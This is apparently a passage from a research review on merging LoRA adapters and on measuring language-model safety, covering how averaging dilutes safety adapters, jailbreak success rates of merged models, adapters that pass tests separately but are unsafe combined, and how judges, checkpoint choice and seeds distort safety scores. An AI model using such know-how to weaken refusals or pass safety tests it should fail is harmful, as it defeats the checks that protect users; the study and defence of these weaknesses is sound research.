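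Other rules are meant to resolve conflicts between adapters. TIES first discards each adapter's smallest changes. For each weight, it then compares the total of the remaining increases with the total of the remaining decreases, and averages only the changes in the direction with the larger total. Suppose a safety adapter raises a weight by 0.04 and three task adapters each lower it by 0.01. An equal average raises the weight by 0.0025, while TIES raises it by 0.04. If the safety adapter had raised the weight by only 0.02, TIES would have lowered it by 0.01, because the decreases total 0.03. According to Hugging Face's *Model merging* guide, operators can also run DARE, the random dropping and rescaling used with RESTA, before TIES.

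An operator can also keep the adapters separate and switch between them. vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* guide describes how this serving software applies an adapter to a shared base model for each request. Switching prevents task adapters from interfering with each other, but a safety adapter then protects only the requests that load it.

### How averaging dilutes a safety adapter

If an operator averages a safety adapter equally with three task adapters, the layer becomes

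W = W₀ + ¼ΔW_safety + ¼(ΔW₁ + ΔW₂ + ΔW₃)

A safety update of (2,0) then contributes only (0.5,0), a quarter of its original size. The task adapters may add to that or cancel it. If they contribute a combined (−0.5,1), they cancel the safety adapter's change in the first direction.

Dilution is worse if the software averages the thin matrices A and B separately and then multiplies the averages. The safety adapter's own product BA then has a weight of ¼ × ¼, or one-sixteenth. The merged update also contains twelve products that pair one adapter's B with another's A, even though those matrices were not trained to work together.

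Refusal is not a linear function of the weights, so scaling down the safety adapter's update does not reduce refusals in proportion. As a simplified example, suppose a model refuses a request when an internal score reaches 1. The score is 0.6 without the safety adapter, and the full adapter adds 0.8. Half the adapter raises the score to 1, so the model still refuses, but a quarter raises it only to 0.8, so the model complies.

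Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B-IT to refuse jailbreak prompts and another to label medical prompts by how harmful they were. The refusal model refused 88.0% of jailbreak prompts, the labelling model 0.8% and the original model 28.7%. They then averaged the two fine-tuned models equally, which halves each one's fine-tuning changes. The merged model refused 81.1% of jailbreak prompts, far above the 44.4% midpoint between the two. It also refused 19.0% of harmless prompts, compared with 7.1% for the original model.

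Accuracy at labelling harm fell from 77.0% to 12.7%, worse than guessing among the four labels. Choudhary and colleagues think refusals held up better mainly because refusal training had changed each layer four to five times as much as labelling training. When they trained the refusal model on 9,000 examples instead of about 262,000, it declined 77.0% of jailbreak prompts on its own, 58.8% after averaging, and 29.2% after merging with DARE and TIES. These experiments used full fine-tuning on a small model, so they show that refusals can persist after merging but not how much of its effect a typical safety adapter would keep at a quarter of its strength.

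Another form of dilution, mixing a model's weights with those of its base model, had a less encouraging result. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tried this with instruction-trained Gemma and Qwen models and reports that scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, became less safe and levelled off near the base models' scores. The paper argues that any such mixture is at least as safe as the base model. That may usually be true, but it doesn't follow from how the two original models behave, because behavior need not change steadily as their weights are mixed.

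### Why separate checks do not settle the combination

*Safe LoRA* shows how a threshold can make the order of checking and merging matter. Its projector C is linear, so projecting two updates and then adding them gives the same result as adding them first:

C(ΔW₁ + ΔW₂) = CΔW₁ + CΔW₂

But the method projects an update only if its cosine similarity with the projected version is below τ. Suppose the safe direction is (1,0), τ is 0.7 and the two updates are (3,4) and (4,3). Their similarities are 0.6 and 0.8, so the method projects only the first, to (3,0), and the total is (7,3). If the operator adds the updates first, the sum (7,7) has a similarity of about 0.71 and passes unchanged. With τ at 0.75, the separate checks still give (7,3) but checking the sum gives (7,0), so neither order is always safer.

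Behavioral tests have the same limitation. Ding reported in *Colluding LoRA* (2026) that adapters can each pass a safety test but be unsafe when combined.

### Adding harmless skills to an aligned model

Early work on merging and safety concentrated on combining aligned models with unaligned ones. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) found that popular merging methods passed on misalignment along with expertise. This leaves open what happens when nobody intended any of the merged components to be unsafe.

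Ma and colleagues merged a harmless mathematics adapter into three chat models, using four merging rules and five strengths. On 400 harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 20% to as low as 9% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 17% to as low as 7% on Llama-3.1-8B. On Mistral-7B, it rose from 48% to between 51% and 65% across the mathematics merges and a parallel set of merges with an uncensored model. The apparent improvements on Qwen and Llama mostly came from how the judges scored copyright requests, so the mathematics adapter probably didn't make those models safer.

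The base model mattered much more than the merging rule, since the four rules gave results within 3.5 percentage points of each other. An adapter could therefore be harmless on one model and weaken refusals on another. The adapter's training data also mattered. On Qwen, a coding adapter raised the rate from 20% to 24%, while one trained on Alpaca's general instructions raised it to 28%.

Merged models that looked safe were sometimes easy to jailbreak. Trying six public jailbreak templates on each request succeeded 66–76% of the time on Qwen with the mathematics adapter, but 22–24% of the time on Llama. The merge did not necessarily cause this weakness, since the templates succeeded 60% of the time on Gemma-2-9B after the merge and 64% before it. A test of a merged model therefore needs the unmerged model as a baseline.

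### Combining a safety adapter with several task adapters

*Are we Merging the Right Models?* (Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler, 2026) is the closest published test of the dilution example. They trained separate LoRA adapters for safety, mathematics, coding, following instructions and multilingual questions, then merged all five, so an equal average kept one-fifth of each. They measured refusals on HarmBench and accuracy on the other four tasks.

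The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. The first two columns of figures use each adapter's checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The last column gives the highest refusal rate among eight training lengths.

| Merging rule | Refusal rate | Average task accuracy | Highest refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average | 25.5% | 48.1% | 25.5% |
| Task arithmetic | 42.0% | 58.2% | 50.0% |
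| TIES | 53.5% | 51.1% | 68.5% |
| DARE and TIES | 53.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% |

An operator who chose a merging rule by task accuracy would pick task arithmetic, which had a refusal rate 11.5 points lower than TIES. Greedy soup adds an adapter only if it improves accuracy on held-out questions, so it can leave out the safety adapter. Its refusal rate was 23.0%. With equal averaging, smaller models refused fewer requests, at most 8.5% at 0.8 billion parameters and 12.5% at 2 billion.

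These results fit the dilution account, but they don't show how much protection the merge removed, because Kozodoi and colleagues don't report refusal rates for the original models or for the safety adapter alone. They also don't report over-refusal, so some of the advantage of TIES could come from a model that refuses too readily.

A single average can also hide a loss of safety. He, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *MergeBench*, summarize a merged model by averaging the share of each specialist's performance that it keeps. A model that kept 95% on four ordinary skills and 40% on refusal would score 84%. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates*, recommend also reporting the worst result, and measure how much of each adapter's benefit survives:

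retention = (merged score − base score) / (adapter's own score − base score)

For refusals in Choudhary and colleagues' equal average, this gives (81.1 − 28.7)/(88.0 − 28.7), or about 88%. Tang and colleagues' comparison of merging methods comes from a simulator and pilot runs, so it is weak evidence about which method to use.

### Merging with safety as a goal

Some merging methods are designed to preserve refusals. *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) removes the parts of a safety adapter that overlap with directions used by a customer's task adapter, then merges the two adapters. In its comparison, this method had a harmful score of 8.4 and task accuracy of 77.5%, while *Safe LoRA* had 18.0 and 63.3%. Some ordinary merging methods had slightly lower harmful scores but lost more task accuracy.

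This is direct evidence that a safety adapter can work alongside a task adapter. However, the customer's adapter was trained with a special procedure that limited how much harmful behavior it learned. The comparison with *Safe LoRA* therefore tests the training and the merge together, and the result may not apply to an adapter downloaded from a stranger.

Other methods merge whole models. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-Offs in LLMs* (Thakkar et al., 2024) reported large safety improvements in medical and financial models with little or no loss of specialist performance. *LED-Merging* (2025) selects which neurons to merge so that safety and task changes interfere less. Combining an aligned Llama-3-8B model with a coding model gave an attack success rate of 14.75%, compared with 61.25% for the coding model alone. Merging with a mathematics model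 lowered accuracy on school mathematics to 52.4%, from 79.0% for the specialist alone. TIES, another merging method, scored 53.0%, so much of that loss was not specific to LED-Merging.

Ma and colleagues' SubSafe-Merge removes the part of each incoming update that lies in directions linked to refusal. They find these directions by taking the difference between the original model and a version with its refusals removed. When they merged a model uncensored in the same way into Qwen, the method lowered the attack success rate from 46% to 18% and left mathematics accuracy at 80%. But when the merged model had been uncensored by further training instead, the rate fell only from 47% to 45%. Almost none of that model's update lay in the directions that SubSafe-Merge removes, so a check based on those directions would not have flagged it.

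### Adapters that people share

Liu, Je and colleagues (2026), in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, report that Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters. They collected 958 user-contributed adapters for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct and tested ways of merging them. Merging could improve on the original model, but it had little advantage over training a new adapter on the examples used to tune the merge. When the merge included that new adapter, it worked about as well with the downloaded adapters' weights replaced by random numbers. An operator who merges strangers' adapters may therefore take on their safety risk for little benefit.

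Shared adapters are often unsuitable for the model an operator wants to use. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) randomly sampled 80 adapters from search results for two popular models. Only six named the exact base model and changed its weights more than trivially. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 named a different base model, often another version of the intended one. Many of those presumably work well on the models they were made for.

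Merging in an adapter made for a different base model can greatly reduce accuracy and be hard to notice. Adding one adapter made for Llama 3 to a merge of four adapters for Llama 3.1 lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 61.5% to 38.1%. But on ten short prompts, the mismatched adapter changed the model's output about as much as a legitimate one. Checking the adapter's declared base model revealed the mismatch immediately.

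Even the four suitable adapters interfered with each other. In Aharon and colleagues' main experiment, adding them at full strength reduced mathematics accuracy from 70.7% to 60.3% and coding accuracy from 62.8% to 44.5%. When every update was halved, accuracy was 70.5% in mathematics and 56.1% in coding. An operator would have good reason to halve the updates, but halving a safety adapter too could weaken refusals, and Aharon and colleagues did not measure refusals.

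Ma and colleagues note that public sites also host tens of thousands of merged models. However, no published survey appears to cover which adapters operators combine in working services, or how often those combinations refuse harmful requests. The safety figures come from combinations that researchers assembled in laboratories.

### Choosing which combinations to test

Testing every possible combination is impractical. A collection of n adapters contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10,000 adapters make 49,995,000 pairs. At one minute per pair, testing them all on one machine would take about 95 years. Tang and colleagues point out that a set of three can conflict even if every pair in it looks safe, and there are about 167 billion sets of three. Different merging rules and weights further multiply the number of tests.

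An operator can avoid most of these tests by restricting what the service allows. The table assumes a collection of 10,000 adapters and one test per combination.

| Policy | Tests needed | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Test each adapter alone | 10,000 | Every combination |
| Always load the same safety adapter and allow one task adapter per request | 10,000 | Nothing the service allows, if the weights and merging rule stay fixed |
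| Test every pair | 49,995,000 | Larger sets, and pairs at other weights |
| Test only the combinations the service offers | 200 if it offers 200 | Combinations it does not offer |

Testing only the adapter combinations the service offers is usually the most practical choice, provided the software blocks all others. This requires much more testing if customers can upload adapters and mix them freely. The operator could then allow only one task adapter at a time, or test each new combination when a customer requests it and delay access until it passes.

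If 300 randomly chosen pairs all pass, the operator can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of pairs would fail. But in a collection this large, that could still leave up to about 500,000 failing pairs, and a malicious supplier could direct customers to one of them. Weight-based predictions such as Ma and colleagues' could help the operator decide which pairs to test first, but they failed on the second uncensored model, so they should not replace testing.

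The operator also needs a record of the base model, adapter versions, weights and merging rule used in each test. *Compress then Merge* (2026) warns that merging several adapters into one makes it harder to trace a behavior to the supplier responsible. With this record and the original files, the operator can repeat a failed test with one adapter removed at a time to find which ones the failure depends on.

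## Studies of how safety is measured

A lower attack success rate after a repair may mean that the model behaves more safely, or it may result from a judge that misreads the answers, the choice of test prompts, or ordinary variation between training runs. Researchers have measured several of these effects, and some are as large as the improvements reported for adapter methods.

### Testing safety and accuracy together

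For *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, researchers at the National Research Council Canada used LoRA to fine-tune the chat models Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-3-4B and Qwen-3-8B. They used five harmless datasets: general instructions (Alpaca), school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice school science (ARC), more advanced science questions with worked reasoning (Science10k), and true-or-false questions about a passage (BoolQ). For each model and dataset they tried four LoRA settings, combining a rank of 16 or 64 with adapters on either two attention matrices or all the linear layers. They trained for five epochs and tested the model after each one.

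A program can check the answers for every dataset except Alpaca, so accuracy on those datasets can be used to choose the settings and training length. Developers normally choose the ones that give the best accuracy, and a safety test at arbitrary settings may be run on a model that nobody would deploy.

The safety test used 1,840 harmful prompts: 1,200 from two parts of BeaverTails, 440 from SORRY-Bench and 200 from XSTest. Llama Guard 3 labelled each answer safe or unsafe. For the Alpaca models, SORRY-Bench's own evaluator also judged whether each answer complied with the request.

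Harmfulness generally rose during the first one or two epochs and then fell. By the last epoch, both 8-billion-parameter models were on average about as safe as the original models. Anyone who stopped training after one epoch would have reported a greater loss of safety than a customer training for accuracy would see.

### Incoherent answers judged unsafe

Some models fine-tuned on ARC or BoolQ, which train a model to reply with a single letter or word, answered harmful requests in the same way. A Llama-3.1-8B model trained on BoolQ replied "FALSE" when asked for a guide to destroying evidence of a murder. This reply is not a refusal, but it does not help anyone destroy evidence. Llama Guard still labelled many incoherent answers unsafe, probably because they were unlike its training data.

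This could greatly exaggerate the benefit of a repair. After training on ARC, the most accurate Qwen-3-4B checkpoint gave harmful answers 48.7% of the time with plain LoRA and 5.8% with Safe LoRA. Much of that 43-point drop may have occurred only because the Safe LoRA model was writing sentences again. A search for refusal phrases would have the same problem, as it did in the tests of Antidote.

The Canadian study recommends reporting the perplexity of the answers, a measure of how unusual the text is, alongside every safety score. It measured perplexity with GPT-2, an older language model, and found that Qwen-3-4B's rate of harmful answers rose as perplexity rose. Perplexity is only a rough guide because repetitive text can have low perplexity, so someone should also read a sample of the answers.

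Researchers can also remove incoherent answers before scoring, but a defense that makes a model incoherent would then have fewer answers counted against it. Researchers who do this should also report how many answers they removed.

### When refusal and harmfulness disagree

For the models trained on Alpaca, the share of answers that complied was generally higher than the share that Llama Guard classified as harmful. A model can respond to a dangerous request with safe, general information, which counts as compliance but not as harm. The two measures agreed more closely on larger models. On Llama-3.2-1B, harmfulness fell between the first and fifth epochs while compliance rose overall, so whether further training appeared to make the model safer depended on the measure.

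A compliance score can hide large differences in how toxic responses are. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) asked two fine-tuned models for political insults to use at a family dinner. One produced a bland remark about the economy, which a toxicity detector scored 0.04 out of 1. The other produced a string of abuse, which scored 0.90. SORRY-Bench's evaluator counted both responses as fulfilling the request.

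The choice of evaluator may also partly explain why these two studies got different results for longer training. Fraser and colleagues used the compliance evaluator and found that harmfulness rose or stayed level after the first epoch. The later study mainly used Llama Guard and found that harmfulness usually fell. But it also used a learning rate ten times as high and mostly different datasets, which may have contributed to the difference.

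### How the benchmark can reverse a result

After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B had a much lower harmful rate than the original model on SORRY-Bench but a higher one on BeaverTails-Intent, even though Llama Guard judged the responses on both. Whether training appeared to make the model safer or less safe therefore depended on the benchmark.

Pooling the prompts gives a single result that depends on the mixture, and here the two BeaverTails sets supply 65% of the prompts. The researchers built BeaverTails-Intent by having GPT-4o pick out clearly harmful requests. GPT-4o's classifications matched their own on 78 of 100 prompts, so some prompts in the set may be more ambiguous than its name suggests.

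Rankings of models have the same problem. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared 26 small language models on five benchmark suites and found that a model could rank high on one and much lower on another. Researchers comparing defenses should therefore report results for each benchmark, especially if the average hides a reversal in ranking.

### Choosing a checkpoint

The Canadian study also compared Safe LoRA with plain LoRA. The researchers picked the most accurate checkpoint for plain LoRA, but for Safe LoRA they reported both the checkpoint with the fewest harmful answers and the most accurate one. Each cell below gives task accuracy, then the share of harmful answers.

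| Model and task | Plain LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, safest | Safe LoRA, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 68.5%, 6.9% | 49.7%, 2.5% | 67.8%, 3.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 74.1%, 3.6% | 67.7%, 3.3% | 69.9%, 6.7% |
| Qwen-3-4B, mathematics | 72.8%, 8.5% | 78.1%, 6.6% | 79.1%, 6.9% |
| Qwen-3-8B, science | 77.7%, 5.7% | 67.8%, 6.6% | 75.9%, 9.7% |

The original Llama-3.1-8B scored 45.9% in mathematics. The safest Safe LoRA checkpoint kept only about 17% of the improvement from fine-tuning, while the most accurate one kept about 97% and still halved the harmful rate. Safe LoRA was clearly useful here, but only with the most accurate checkpoint. On Qwen-3-8B trained for science, it worsened both accuracy and the harmful rate whichever checkpoint the researchers chose.

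Safety and accuracy figures have to come from the same checkpoint, because an operator can deploy only one. A paper could make the method look better by combining the best safety score from one checkpoint with the best accuracy from another. For Llama in science, that would give 3.3% harmful answers and 69.9% accuracy, which looks slightly safer than plain LoRA. But the checkpoint with 69.9% accuracy gave harmful answers 6.7% of the time, nearly twice plain LoRA's rate.

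The comparison is also biased toward Safe LoRA when its safest checkpoint is used, because plain LoRA's checkpoint was not chosen the same way. Across the four models and the four tasks with checkable answers, the safest Safe LoRA checkpoint had a lower harmful rate than plain LoRA in 15 of 16 cases. When both methods' checkpoints were chosen for accuracy, Safe LoRA's rate was lower in 11 cases, one of them by only 0.02 points. Four of those 11 cases involved ARC, where incoherent answers may have raised plain LoRA's rate.

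Choosing the lowest of many scores also makes a method look safer by chance. Suppose 20 checkpoints, the number available for each model and task, all have a true harmful rate of 5%. On 1,840 prompts, each measured rate has a standard error of

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,840) ≈ 0.5 percentage points

If the errors were independent, the lowest of the 20 rates would average about 4%. With 100 prompts, it would average about 1.4%. Checkpoints from the same run tend to make similar mistakes, so the real effect is probably smaller. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and reporting its score on another. Searches for the most damaging attack have the opposite bias and overstate the damage, because the worst of many measured results is partly due to chance.

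### Variation between runs and samples

Fraser and colleagues trained two small models on Alpaca and Dolly, repeating each run with five random seeds and changing nothing else. The gap between seeds was widest for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, which fulfilled from 73% to 82% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench. If the 73% run had included a useless defense, a researcher comparing it with the 82% run could have credited the defense with a nine-point improvement. Reruns of RepNoise and TAR showed that data order and training software can add still more variation.

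Repeating the training with different seeds makes such errors less likely. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between one defended run and one undefended run has a standard error of 4√2, or 5.7 points. With five runs of each, the standard error falls to 4√(2/5), or 2.5 points. A researcher with only one run of each also could not estimate the standard deviation.

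Repeated runs on one base model still miss some of the variation in safety results. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 models with 1 billion parameters, all given the same safety training. The order of examples in that training accounted for 19% of the variance in how often the models failed to refuse, the original training data for 49%, and differences between training runs on the same original data for 32%. These experiments did not use adapters, but they suggest that testing a method with five seeds on Llama gives little information about how it will work on Qwen.

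A model can also answer the same prompt differently each time. Its temperature setting controls how randomly it chooses each token. In *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025), four models answered 876 harmful requests under 20 combinations of temperature and seed. Between 18% and 28% of the requests got inconsistent verdicts. For Llama-3.1-8B, a single answer matched the majority verdict 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen therefore recommends sampling more answers per request when the temperature is higher.

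Responses to copyright requests were by far the least stable. Many of the changes were between refusal and a partial answer, so a benchmark with many copyright requests may give noisier results without revealing much about serious harm. Testing at temperature 0 gives steadier results but may miss failures that occur when the service uses a higher temperature.

### Errors by automated judges

A safety repair often changes how a model writes as well as whether it refuses, and automated judges are sensitive to style. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of harmful answers raised the share that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 judges on which of two sources was safer and found that apologetic wording alone could shift their preferences by up to 98%. Combining several judges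 reduced this effect but did not remove it. Refusal training often teaches a model to apologise, so a judge could rate a model with a safety adapter as safer because it apologises before giving a harmful answer.

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that rewording the judge's instructions moved scores by up to 24 points and changed the order of models in the middle of the ranking. This shows that the benchmarks leave too much undefined, but it doesn't establish which wording is right.

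*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested automated judges against people's ratings of 6,642 answers to jailbreak attempts and plain harmful requests. On a balanced subset, four judges, including Llama Guard 3, did only slightly better than the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. However, people had rated only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most of the obvious refusals. Those are easy to classify, so the judges may make fewer errors on an ordinary test, but their verdicts on harder answers need checking.

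Judge errors can create an improvement if they differ between the damaged and repaired models. Let f be the share of answers that the judge flags as harmful, π the share of those that really are harmful, and μ the share of unflagged answers that are harmful. The true harmful rate is

πf + μ(1 − f)

Suppose the judge flags 40% of the damaged model's answers as harmful, but only half of those are harmful. It then flags 20% of the repaired model's answers, and all of those are harmful. If the judge misses no harmful answers, both models have a true harmful rate of 20%, although the reported rate has halved.

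A judge's false positives can inflate the measured success of attacks that try many times. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and one flag counts as a success, an attack that gets only harmless answers in 100 independent tries still has a 63% chance of being counted as successful (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, therefore recommend accounting for false positives when testing such attacks. They also compared two popular judges on about 5.3 million answers and found that the measured attack success rates differed by up to 24 percentage points on some models.

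Using two judges helps to expose such differences, but high agreement between them can be misleading. Suppose each flags 5 of 100 answers and they never flag the same one. They agree on the other 90, so their raw agreement is 90%, yet they disagree about every flagged answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

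Chance agreement here is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so κ is about −0.05, slightly worse than chance.

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found similar cases when they gave judges the same answers in six languages. Two judges were each consistent 99.9% of the time on whether answers about subjects such as finance were refusals, but each had a chance-corrected score of zero. Almost none of the answers were refusals, so the judges had few chances to make mistakes. Vishnubhotla and colleagues warn that chance-corrected scores can also be too low when one label is this common, so researchers should report both figures.

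Judges may also agree on a wrong verdict, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* found for several kinds of request. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defense. When testing a repair, it would make sense to check answers from both the damaged and repaired models, since the judge may make different mistakes on each.

### What a small test can establish

Suppose a repaired model gives no harmful answers to 50 prompts. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)⁵⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

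(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

Several of the 0% failure rates in Li and colleagues' tests of Safe LoRA and Antidote came from 50 prompts each, so the true rates could still be as high as about 6%. When a test finds no failures, a common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of prompts to get an approximate 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate. This gives 6% for 50 prompts, 3% for 100 and 1% for 300.

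When a test finds no failures, the observed failure rate p is 0, so the usual formula for the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 0, as if the test had proved that the model never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests instead. For no failures in 50, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0 to 7.1%, slightly wider than a one-sided interval because it allows for error in both directions. In simulations for *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), 95% Wilson intervals from 50 items contained the true rate about 95% of the time, compared with about 88% for intervals from the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed results.

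The 6% limit holds only if the prompts are independent examples of the requests the model will face and the judge misses no failures. Fifty rewordings of the same request contain much less information than 50 different requests. Sampling 20 answers to each of 50 prompts shows how consistently the model responds to them, but it still tests only 50 prompts. The limit also doesn't cover attackers who write new prompts in response to the defense.

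Small tests can still detect large effects, as Beyer and colleagues acknowledge. A fall from 95% to 3% is convincing with 50 prompts, while a fall from 9% to 7% is not. When two models answer the same prompts, the comparison depends on the prompts whose verdicts change. Suppose a repair makes 12 of 100 answers safe and 4 others unsafe. The net improvement is 8 points, with an approximate standard error of

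√(12 + 4 − 8²/100) / 100 ≈ 3.9 percentage points

The plausible improvement therefore runs from roughly 0 to 16 points, even though three times as many answers became safe as became unsafe.

### What to report for an adapter method

A sound report gives all of the following results for a single deployable checkpoint and compares them with results for the original and unrepaired models. If it makes a claim about safe directions in the weights, it also needs a matched control.

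| Result | What the researchers should give |
|---|---|
| Utility | Accuracy on the customer's task and on general tasks |
| Coherence | Perplexity of the safety answers and the share that make no sense |
| Over-refusal | Refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones |
| Variation between runs | The average and worst result over several training seeds |
| Evaluators | Separate scores for compliance and harmfulness, with a sample checked by hand |
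| Uncertainty | The number of prompts and an interval for each rate and each important difference |

Beyer and colleagues found that defense papers seldom report over-refusal, although it is easy to add to an evaluation because it needs only one answer to each harmless prompt and no search for an attack. The Canadian study used XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts but left out its 250 safe ones, so its results don't show whether Safe LoRA made the models overcautious. It also varied the LoRA settings without reporting repeated seeds for each setting, which makes some of its smaller differences hard to interpret.

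Repeated training takes the most compute. Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to consider whether five runs of one model might be more useful than one run each of five models. Repeated runs should come first when a study claims that one repair is a few points better than another. If it claims that the repair works on models in general, it also needs to test several models.
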